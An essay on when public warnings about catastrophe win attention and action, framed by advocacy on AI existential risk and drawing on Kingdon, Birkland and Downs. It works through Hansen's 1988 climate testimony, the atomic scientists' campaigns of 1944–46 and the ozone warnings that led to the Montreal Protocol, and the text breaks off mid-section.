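# When public warnings about AI catastrophe are heard: timing and audience

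## What it means for a warning to land, and why its date might matter

Some AI researchers, and some people outside the field, believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and the risk of one is called an existential risk. People who believe AI poses this risk usually want governments and companies to act, so they sign open letters, write books, give interviews and testify before legislatures. They have to decide when to do these things and whom to address.

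The date of a warning can matter because audiences don't judge it on its evidence alone. Legislators and editors can attend to only a few problems at once, and people who warned about earlier dangers sometimes said nearly the same thing twice but were ignored the first time and made front pages the second. Political scientists have tried to explain such differences since the 1970s. Most of their cases are oil spills, earthquakes and pollution, but the explanations are general enough to try applying to AI.

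People who disagree about whether a warning "landed" are often measuring different things, so it helps to separate five measures. Attention is how many people notice the warning, as shown by press coverage and by polls on whether people have heard of the problem. Belief is how likely or serious those people then think the danger is. Agenda status is whether officials and legislators treat the problem as one they may have to act on, for instance by holding hearings or introducing bills. A decision is a commitment, such as a law, a treaty or a budget. Durability is how long any of these effects lasts.

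A warning can be believed and still have little salience, political scientists' term for the weight people give a problem against their other concerns. The American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), part of Spencer Weart's history of global warming, reports that in 1981 only 38% of American adults told pollsters they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. Yet when pollsters described the problem, nearly two-thirds of respondents called it somewhat or very serious. Most of them would never have raised it themselves. They were willing to believe in the danger, but it had almost no salience for them.

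### Windows, events and cycles

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of political timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described policymaking as three streams that run more or less separately. The first is problems, which are conditions that people have come to think somebody should fix. The second is proposals, which specialists develop whether or not anyone in power is asking for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of government and the national mood. A policy window is the short period in which an advocate can join all three. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who review research on the model, stress how fleeting this period often is.

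Policy windows open when a new problem appears, when an old one gets a new definition, or when the government or the national mood changes. *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a Commons Library guide for campaigners, notes in its summary of Kingdon that some of these dates are predictable. Windows close, usually unused, when the crisis passes, when key people leave, when the problem seems fixed, or when no single proposal wins out. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that advocates need a solution before policymakers start paying attention, because attention tends to move on before anyone can design one.

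So on Kingdon's account, the best time for a warning is when a window is open and the person giving the warning also has a proposal ready. Earlier warnings are still useful for what Kingdon called "softening up", the long process in which advocates get specialists and the public used to an idea before anyone is ready to adopt it.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events, which are one of the things that open windows. They are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. In *After Disaster*, Birkland examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their political effects differed greatly. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the Alaskan coast in 1989, public outrage at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The partial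 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Birkland explains that its effects were hard to see and that nuclear politics was already polarised. His later article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) adds that an event's influence depends heavily on which groups are organised around the issue, since some try to expand the issue afterwards and others try to contain it.

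Birkland's work favours speaking soon after an event, then, with two qualifications. People must be able to see the harm, and somebody must already be organised to use it. (A fourteen-year deadlock also means that people had spent fourteen years arguing over legislation, which is Kingdon's point about proposals again.)

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, was more interested in how attention ends. He argued that most domestic problems in the United States pass through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the pre-problem stage, experts and advocates know about a danger but the public doesn't much care. Then a crisis brings alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm about solving the problem. Next, people realise what a solution would cost. Interest then gradually declines, and the problem ends up in what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences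 of interest" (quoted in Cahn).

On this account, the best moment for a warning is the stage of alarm, before people have considered what a solution would cost. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) gives this some support. It tested the model against records of government activity and found that organisations were busiest during or immediately after the peak of public concern. Downs also thought that institutions and programmes created during the alarm usually outlive it, which gives campaigners a reason to press for something permanent while the alarm lasts.

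These accounts all concern when people will act, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, asked when acting still works. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can easily change it but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, firms, jobs and infrastructure depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. An early warning therefore has little evidence behind it, and by the time the evidence is strong, a warning may come too late to change anything. Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to correct, rather than looking for a perfect date in between, so that a late discovery would do less damage.

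For AI, the conflict between these two kinds of advice is sharp, because the event that alarms people might come when systems are already very dangerous. Oliver Guest, then writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, raised this worry in a 2023 blog post that introduced the "risk awareness moment", the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high among the relevant audiences that extreme measures become possible. The cause could be an AI failure, often called a warning shot, or it could be a new book. Guest pointed out that if the cause is a system powerful enough to do great damage, one capable of an existential catastrophe may soon follow, leaving little time to act.

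The phrase "relevant audiences" in the definition is useful because different measures need different people to be worried. An agreement between AI companies might need only the companies' leaders, while national regulation needs people in government and perhaps the public. Guest thought that several audiences had moved closer to such a moment in the months before he wrote, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but he did not expect every group to have one. Such a moment would not be enough by itself, because institutions may be unable to act in time, people may decide that the benefits of AI are worth the danger, and countries that agree about the danger may still not trust each other to keep their promises.

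### Hansen before the Senate

The standard example of a warning that failed and then succeeded comes from climate science. James Hansen, a climatologist who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified to the US Senate about global warming in June 1986, in November 1987 and on 23 June 1988. *Accommodating Climate Change Science* (Besel, 2013) compares the three appearances.

In 1986 Hansen talked mostly about how climate models work. Senator John Chafee asked him not to go too fast, and soon had to ask what the green on a map stood for. In 1987 Hansen promised senators the results of his simulations, then spent much of his time on scenarios. He called one of them the most plausible, but guessed that the world was heading somewhere between that one and a worse one. In 1988 he opened with three conclusions. He said that the earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental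 measurements began, that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with a high degree of confidence, and that the effect was already large enough to change the odds of extreme events such as summer heat waves.

| | 9–10 November 1987 | 23 June 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Models show large warming to come | Warming has begun, and the greenhouse effect is very probably the cause |
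| Order | Method and scenarios first | Conclusions first |
| Doubts | Caveats and guesses throughout | One sentence near the end on the need for better models and observations |
| Weather | A rainy November day | 99°F (37°C) in Washington, drought across much of the country |
| Audience | "Six or seven people", as the chairman remembered it | A packed room with television cameras |
| *New York Times* | Nothing | Front page and "Quotation of the Day" |

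Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, chaired both hearings. Within a year of the second, he told a Time magazine conference that two or three of the people at the 1987 hearing had been lost tourists.

Hansen's underlying view hardly changed, but in 1988 he made a new claim. According to the American Institute of Physics history, he had told Congress in 1986 and 1987 that warming would become apparent within a decade or so. In 1988 he said that it *had* become apparent. Hansen (2021) explains the calculation in *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs. The world had warmed by 0.4°C over the previous two decades, three times the standard deviation of year-to-year global temperature (about 0.13°C), so the chance that the warming was an unforced fluctuation was below 1%. This was the basis for his famous "99 percent confidence" that the trend was real. He claimed only "a high degree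 of confidence" about its cause, a distinction that many later retellings omit.

Some of the legend about Wirth's part in the timing is false. In a 2007 interview quoted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2010), Wirth said that he and his staff had opened the hearing room's windows the night before so that the air conditioning would not work, and that they had picked the date to match the hottest part of the Washington summer. According to *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reporting by the *Washington Post* and Wirth's own later clarifications showed this account to be inaccurate. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes for a book on the climate debate, keep Wirth's original version, treat his retraction as a symptom of a poisoned political atmosphere, and refer readers to the *Post*'s fact-check of March 2015. That is a weak reason to prefer an account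 Wirth himself has withdrawn, so the story about the windows is best left out of the history.

There is better evidence that the season was chosen deliberately. Time reported soon after the events that Wirth had wanted a summer hearing because he hoped hot weather would make people pay attention. Besel and the American Institute of Physics history both trace the idea to Hansen, who suggested after the November hearing that people would listen when it was hot. A summer date made hot weather more likely, but the record temperature that day and the drought were luck.

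### How much of the difference was the date?

Too much besides the weather changed between the two hearings to treat them as an experiment on its effect. By the second hearing, Hansen had rewritten his message and cut his caveats. His simulations were complete, and a journal had accepted the paper describing them. Wirth had read the testimony and moved him to the front of the programme. The day before, Hansen telephoned the environmental lobbyist Rafe Pomerance to ensure good press coverage, and at the hearing Senator Dale Bumpers told those present that what they were about to hear deserved headlines in every newspaper in America. It was also an election year, and by Hansen's account the officials who vetted government testimony weren't especially watchful about climate and approved his with minimal edits. At the 1987 hearing, by contrast, the Deputy Secretary of Commerce had said that nobody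 had confirmed any direct climate change from carbon dioxide.

The 1986 hearing also took place in June, but the *Washington Post* ran only one article about it and the *New York Times* ran none. A summer date alone was therefore not enough to attract much coverage.

The greenhouse effect could also make the front page without a heat wave. In 1981 the *New York Times* put it there for the first time, in a story based on one of Hansen's scientific papers. The *Times* did so again in 1983, when the Environmental Protection Agency warned of possible catastrophe and the National Academy of Sciences published a reassuring report days later. Reporters are drawn to disagreement, and this one reached national television. By 1984, though, coverage was falling again.

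After Hansen spoke, the events of the summer of 1988 kept giving editors new reasons to return to the subject. Drought and heat continued for weeks. At the end of June, a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto called on governments to restrict greenhouse gases, and many reporters who would normally have ignored such a meeting attended. Hurricane Gilbert and the fires in Yellowstone National Park followed.

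Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, argued that scientists' claims had failed to attract much public attention until extraordinary heat and drought created a "social scare", and that environmental claims generally do best when they "piggyback on dramatic real-world events". The stories of 1981 and 1983 suggest that this is too strong as a claim about attention of any kind, but it is convincing as an explanation of how much attention there was in 1988 and how long it lasted. The drought doesn't fit neatly into Birkland's concept of a focusing event, since droughts build up slowly, but it did have the visible harm that he found so important after the *Exxon Valdez*.

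The evidence also has a selection problem. Scholars write about this pair of hearings because the second one worked. They study warnings that were timed to a hot summer but failed less closely, so the pair cannot show how often the tactic succeeds.

### What the warning achieved

Attention to global warming rose sharply in 1988. American newspapers published ten times as many articles on it as in 1987, according to the American Institute of Physics history. Public awareness rose less than people often suppose. In September 1988, 58% of Americans recalled having heard or read about the greenhouse effect, usually compared with 38% in 1981. But about half the public already knew of the problem when the summer began, so the summer itself probably accounts for less than half of that rise. A 1989 poll that Besel cites put the figure at 79%.

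Belief is harder to judge. A majority in some 1988 polls called the greenhouse effect "very" or "extremely" serious, but the 1981 question offered different answer choices, and people were already fairly worried then when asked.

Timing the warning to the weather also had drawbacks. Hansen had told senators that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect, and the report reprinted in the Associated Press' *AP Was There* (2018) said so in its first sentence. Hansen recalls that most other coverage said he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. He went on a Sunday television programme with a pair of large dice to correct the impression. One had two red sides for hot summers, to represent the climate people were used to, and the other had four, for the end of the century. The climatologist Stephen Schneider worried that the public would dismiss the whole science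 at the next cold, wet season. The following winter was particularly cold, and press attention fell as the weather returned to normal.

Ungar saw that fall as part of the same process, in which a dramatic event makes an audience receptive and the audience becomes less so as the event fades. Downs would have expected it too. But the warning proved more durable than the fall in coverage suggests. Coverage settled at a much higher average level than in the early 1980s, and leading scientific journals, which had carried one or two significant climate papers a year, began to publish one almost every week.

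Congress took up the subject at once, and members introduced about 32 climate bills, but they had not agreed on the kind of proposal Kingdon thought essential. Hansen had never offered a proposal. When Chafee asked him in 1986 what he would do about warming if he were king, he said he sounded like "a befuddled scientist" and wanted to understand the problem better before ordering anything dramatic. In 1988 Wirth argued for energy conservation, alternative energy and reforestation, which he thought worthwhile whatever the science showed. Senator Pete Domenici steered the discussion towards incremental steps.

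The politics looked promising for a few months. George H. W. Bush, campaigning for president that August, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect" and to convene an international conference. After the election, his chief of staff, John Sununu, opposed even a framework convention on climate, and in May 1989 he ordered American delegates to a meeting in Geneva to commit to nothing. In Guest's terms, much of the public and a good part of the Senate had come close to a risk awareness moment, but Sununu, who controlled the American negotiating position, had not. Collingridge's dilemma also applied, because by the time the warming stood out from the noise, the whole economy ran on the fuels that caused it. Sununu objected largely to the cost of changing that.

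Two international decisions followed Hansen's testimony. Later in 1988, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Planning for it had begun in 1987, so the testimony can at most have improved its reception. In June 1992, governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro, and Bush signed for the United States. The convention committed its members to the goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions, largely because the United States refused to accept them.

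## The atomic scientists before and after Hiroshima, 1944–1946

The physicists who built the atomic bomb started warning about it more than a year before the public knew it existed. They expected it to set off an arms race with the Soviet Union, and thought only international control of atomic energy could prevent one. Until the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, they could legally warn only people with clearance, and they changed none of the decisions they cared about. Within a year of Hiroshima, scientists from the same laboratories had helped to stop one bill in Congress and pass another, but they didn't get international control.

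### Bohr's two meetings, 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and then learned of the Anglo-American bomb project from the British government. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) quotes at length from the memorandum he wrote for President Roosevelt in July 1944. Bohr wanted the American and British governments to talk, before the bomb was ready, to their allies, including the Soviet Union, about controlling atomic energy.

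This request was modest at first. The governments would only have had to ask each other what they would do if the physics, which was common knowledge in outline, led where it seemed to be leading. They would not have had to hand over any designs at that stage. Control itself would later require far more, because every major technical enterprise, including military ones, would have to admit inspectors.

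Bohr's argument was largely about timing. He thought the war gave the allies a chance to build trust, and that they might lose that chance if they waited for the weapon. In a second memorandum in March 1945, he warned that an offer made after preparations were far advanced could look like "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce". He knew several leading Soviet physicists. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes him as quite certain that, as things then stood, the alliance would not outlast the war.

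Churchill angrily rejected Bohr's idea in the spring of 1944, and Roosevelt listened to it sympathetically in August. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) puts the meetings in the opposite order, but Bohr was already following up with Churchill by letter on 22 May (Bohr, 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*). Roosevelt's sympathy did not last. On 19 September, he and Churchill rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the project, which Bohr had not proposed, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*).

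Three days later Roosevelt told his advisers that Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had arranged Bohr's interview, had come to him worried about what would happen after the war. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), the president had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. Albert Einstein suggested bypassing the politicians by informing leading scientists in other countries. Bohr refused because he thought they should obey the security rules.

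### Chicago, 1945

By March 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, a major Manhattan Project site, had largely finished its main work, and its scientists had time to think about the post-war world. That month one of them, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard, prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt. Szilard had written the 1939 letter, signed by Einstein, that urged Roosevelt to start work on a bomb. Einstein now wrote a letter introducing Szilard, but it was still unopened on Roosevelt's desk when the president died on 12 April.

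President Truman's office sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, and they met in May. Szilard wanted an international agreement, and his memorandum warned that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities by truck and set them off later. Byrnes was more concerned about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary, and Szilard recalled that Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Byrnes refused to show the memorandum to Truman. On 1 June, he recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, and the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, agreed.

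Ten days after that, seven Chicago scientists chaired by James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, finished a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that without an agreement the arms race would start in earnest by "the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. The scientists thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.) They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make it very hard for the United States to persuade anyone that it wanted such weapons abolished. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island to representatives of the United Nations, then the name of the wartime alliance.

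They also proposed that an international board control uranium, either by rationing the ore or by allowing unlimited production and keeping account of every pound mined. But if the government thought agreement unlikely, they advised against an early demonstration too, provided that research could get enough money without one. Other countries would have to enter the race without being sure that the bomb worked, and the United States could use the time to extend its lead. They therefore thought the right time to reveal the danger depended on whether an agreement was within reach.

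Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and historians aren't sure Stimson ever saw the report. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that it left out the lives the bomb might save, and that if the bomb wasn't used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. The first complaint was unfair, since the report discusses saving American lives.

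Four days later, a scientific panel of Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer reported that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out that the panel had changed the demonstration's intended audience. Franck's group wanted to show the bomb to allies to prepare for arms control, but the panel considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender and concluded that it probably wouldn't.

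Szilard then tried a petition. An early version asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. According to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard collected 59 signatures for it in Chicago before softening it to win wider support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), had 69 co-signers. It asked Truman to use the bomb only if he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibilities himself.

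The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how slowly the petition reached Washington. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project and had long disliked Szilard, insisted that it go through official channels. It went from Compton to Groves's deputy, then to Groves, who didn't send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, the military stopped the petition from circulating because its existence implied that the project had a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it.

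### Secrecy, momentum and standing

Secrecy explains the failure of Szilard's petition better than the failure of Bohr's proposal. It limited how many people could sign the petition and gave Groves control over its delivery. Bohr was able to put his case to Roosevelt and Churchill in person despite the secrecy.

The momentum of the war mattered most in 1945. In March, Groves told the undersecretary of war that flinching from using the bomb would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. The Interim Committee made its recommendation before Franck's group finished writing, and Truman noted in his diary on 25 July that the bomb would be used by 10 August. Even if delivered promptly, the petition would have reached Truman after he had all but decided. Accounts differ on whether Franck's group knew how late they were. According to the museum, Compton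 reported the committee's conclusion to Chicago beforehand. Byers, who draws partly on Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), a history of the scientists' movement, thinks Compton left out the advice to use the bomb immediately.

Standing is harder to assess because these messengers were well known, and Bohr and Franck had Nobel Prizes. But Churchill distrusted Bohr, Groves distrusted Szilard, and officials who wanted scientific advice already had Compton and Oppenheimer, who told them something different. Disagreement may be a fourth cause, though it applies unevenly. Churchill and Byrnes understood the warning reasonably well but disagreed with it because they wanted the advantage that Bohr and Szilard were asking them to bargain away.

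Some scientists thought that no warning could work until people had seen the weapon used. In 1944, Szilard wrote to Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, that political action on uranium would hardly be possible until the weapon had been used. Teller told Szilard much the same in a July 1945 letter (reprinted in Wellerstein 2012, *Martian perspectives*). He wrote that the only hope was to get the facts before the people, and that "actual combat-use might even be the best thing" for that purpose.

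### The scientists go to Congress

Teller was right that using the bomb would draw public attention. Hiroshima was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, sudden and visibly terrible. Afterward, reporters and legislators wanted to hear from physicists. Even after Japan's surrender, the Army restricted what project scientists could disclose, but the scientists could now argue about policy in public.

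The scientists were also already organised. Younger scientists in Chicago had held seminars during the war despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes, and Oak Ridge had its own association. Franck's committee became the nucleus of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago*. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, edited it, and in October he and the physicist John Simpson told readers of *Life* that scientists had a duty to warn the public. The *Bulletin* published the Franck Report in May 1946, with cuts by the censor. The wartime warnings had changed no decisions, but through them the scientists had formed a group and worked out their argument.

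The scientists' first fight was over who would run atomic energy in the United States. In October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted in the War Department, that would have allowed serving military officers to hold the top posts in a new atomic agency and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of security. May's committee held one day of hearings and tried to rush the bill through. All four members of the wartime scientific panel supported it at first, but many younger scientists, who had spent years under Groves's rules, did not.

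Scientists' associations from the Manhattan Project's sites sent members to Washington, where they explained the physics to legislators and reporters and argued against military control of atomic energy. The associations soon combined to form what became the Federation of American Scientists. The May–Johnson bill stalled, Truman withdrew his support, and in December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced an alternative bill for civilian control.

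In March 1946 the federation's allies published *One World or None*, a short, popular book of essays by Bohr, Einstein, Oppenheimer, Szilard and others. Katharine Way, one of its two editors, had signed Szilard's petition. In one chapter the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected Hiroshima, described what a similar bomb would do to New York. The book was meant to help readers picture the danger to Americans as clearly as the damage in Japan.

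McMahon's bill nearly lost its provision for civilian control. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946 and strengthened the case for military control, and senators proposed giving officers a large say over the new commission. After another round of protest, they settled for a military liaison committee. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put a commission of five civilians in charge of American atomic energy. The commission lasted until 1975.

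The Act was only a partial victory for scientists who saw openness as the way to international control. They had helped to pass it, but it imposed strict secrecy on atomic information and cut off most exchange with other countries, including Britain, to which Roosevelt had promised full collaboration after the war.

### From Acheson and Lilienthal to Baruch

The government meanwhile prepared a proposal for international control. A committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, began work in January 1946 with advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer was the most influential adviser. The resulting *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), dated 16 March and usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, concluded that a treaty was unlikely to work if it only outlawed the bomb and relied on inspectors to detect violations.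 It proposed that an international agency carry out the dangerous activities itself, such as mining uranium and making fissionable material, and leave safer work to nations and private researchers.

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the advisers conceded that sharing knowledge under the plan would probably end the American monopoly sooner, though they thought it would end anyway.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. When Baruch did so on 14 June 1946, he added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then discuss controls. He also insisted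 that the veto should stay. In July, while the talks were under way, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further.

### Why attention was enough at home but not abroad

Both efforts had a ready proposal and followed the same event, so neither factor can explain the difference. The scientists' campaign could influence Congress because legislators answered to the people reading *Life* and *One World or None*, while Soviet leaders did not. Some of the publicity may even have been counterproductive. In October 1945 Irving Langmuir, a General Electric chemist, told Congress that Soviet science might overtake America's and that the Soviet Union might build enough bombs to destroy everything in the United States. A press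 digest by TASS, the Soviet news agency, treated such claims as slander.

The two decisions also required very different sacrifices. Civilian control moved power within the American government, while international control required the Americans to give up a monopoly and the Soviet government to admit foreigners to its mines and factories while the United States still had the only bombs. Bohr had described a similar situation in March 1945, when he warned that a late offer might look like coercion.

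The American public didn't push hard to give up the country's monopoly on the bomb either. Gallup's polls in the weeks after Hiroshima found that most Americans approved of the bombings and that a large majority wanted the United States to keep control of the bomb rather than give it to the United Nations. People accepted that the weapon was terrible, and many concluded that their own country should be the one to have it. They could believe the scientists' warnings about an arms race and still hold that view, unless they also believed that the monopoly would be short and that the Soviet Union would keep an agreement.

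It is uncertain whether an earlier approach would have worked. Szilard said in a 1960 interview that the United States could probably have got rid of atomic bombs if it had spared Hiroshima and demonstrated the weapon after the war. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that restraint would have won over Stalin. Bohr's 1944 proposal had the best timing of any of these warnings, since the allies were still cooperating and nobody had yet decided how to use the bomb, but the two leaders who could have tried it refused. By then Soviet spies had told Stalin about the project, so he knew that his allies were keeping it from him.

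## The ozone warnings, 1974–1987

Secrecy rules kept the atomic scientists from warning the public until after Hiroshima. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, faced no such rules, and in 1974 they published a warning about the ozone layer based on calculations alone. Less than four years later, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing the chemicals they blamed, although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Countries did not reach an international agreement to limit those chemicals until 1987. By then British scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two members of the American negotiating team have given different accounts of how much the discovery mattered.

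Molina and Rowland's paper appeared in *Nature* on 28 June 1974. It dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used chiefly to propel aerosol sprays and cool refrigerators. CFCs are so unreactive that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they drift up into the stratosphere. Some 20 to 40 kilometres above the ground, ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms (Cl), which then take part in two reactions:

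Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone (O₃) in two reactions. First, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen. Then a free oxygen atom combines with the one the chlorine took, which frees the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer.

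The paper also gave a reason not to wait for proof. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. If production continued at the current rate (about 0.8 million tonnes of the two main types in 1972), concentrations would eventually reach 10 to 30 times their existing level. Because the gases rise so slowly, any ozone loss would probably keep getting worse for some time after it was detected, even if production fell, which made the problem an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

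### Banning aerosols on a forecast

Newspapers took up the warning in the autumn of 1974, and Americans began buying fewer aerosol sprays before any government had acted. The country was in recession, so the warning probably doesn't explain the whole decline. On 17 June 1975 Johnson Wax (SC Johnson), the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosols, announced that it had removed CFC propellants from its production lines. According to the company's website, its chief executive said only that his scientists thought the hypothesis "may be possible". That month Oregon became the first state to ban CFC aerosols.

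Federal officials were more hesitant. According to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology on the New Jersey Institute of Technology's website, a government task force put off its decision until the National Academy of Sciences had reported. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected a request by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, for a ban, citing a lack of evidence. The Academy supported the Molina–Rowland hypothesis in September 1976 but advised the government to postpone regulation. The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a phase-out the next month anyway. They and the Commission announced a timetable in 1977 and the final ban on 17 March 1978. The ban stopped companies from making CFCs for most aerosols in October 1978, from filling cans with them that December, and from shipping the cans between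 states in April 1979.

*Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 2024), a folder of White House papers, contains the FDA's final rule, which records the argument over acting this early. The American Chemical Society objected that no regulation had ever rested on an unverified scientific projection, and called this "a very dangerous precedent". It thought a delay of a year or two would make very little difference to the ozone. The FDA's commissioner replied that scientists had tested several parts of the models, that the added risk of skin cancer was serious, and that the law did not require him to wait until someone was injured. Congress had taken a similar view in 1977, when it allowed the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and endanger public health.

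The ban also caused consumers little disruption, since they could still buy products such as deodorant without the banned gas. In 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the ban would affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans sold in the country each year, and noted that most other aerosols already used different propellants.

### The lull

EPA said in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) to expect a decision the next year on whether to also control CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. No such controls followed, and EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993) has no entry between March 1978 and September 1987.

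One cause was the ban itself, which removed the product people associated with the problem and made the problem look solved. The remaining uses, such as refrigeration, foam insulation and cleaning electronic parts, were harder to replace, and few consumers thought about them. The forecasts also became less alarming. In March 1982, according to NJIT, the National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 9 percent, well below its previous estimate. The Reagan administration, in office since 1981, disliked regulation in general.

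The evidence gave officials little reason to reconsider. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, recalled in testimony to a Senate committee (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005) that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and that the few ground-level readings of ultraviolet light had, if anything, gone down.

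World production of CFCs fell after the mid-1970s as aerosol makers stopped using them, then began to grow again as industry found other uses. This fits the pattern Downs described, in which public interest declines while the problem persists. But specialists kept working on the problem. In 1984 NASA and other agencies began an assessment by about 150 scientists from several countries, and diplomats were negotiating a convention on the ozone layer under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

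### From Vienna to the proof

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which provides for research, monitoring and exchange of information but sets no limits on CFCs |
| 16 May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the British Antarctic Survey's paper on severe springtime ozone loss over Antarctica |
| September 1986 | The main American CFC lobby and DuPont, a leading producer, accept international limits |
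| 1–5 December 1986 | Talks on a protocol to the Vienna Convention begin in Geneva |
| 24 June 1987 | Reagan approves a strong American negotiating position |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| 30 September 1987 | Scientists announce early results from an Antarctic expedition, which point to chlorine as the cause of the hole |
| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, confirms that CFCs are responsible |
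| 1 January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force |

The State Department's *Cable State 319737 to All Diplomatic* told American embassies that the Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of five CFCs, then cut it 20 percent by 1994 and 50 percent by 1999. It also froze the use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

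### What the ozone hole did

Benedick maintained that the ozone hole did not drive the treaty talks. Most scientists regarded it as an anomaly, he said, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. He described the treaty as preventive action, "not a response to harmful developments or events".

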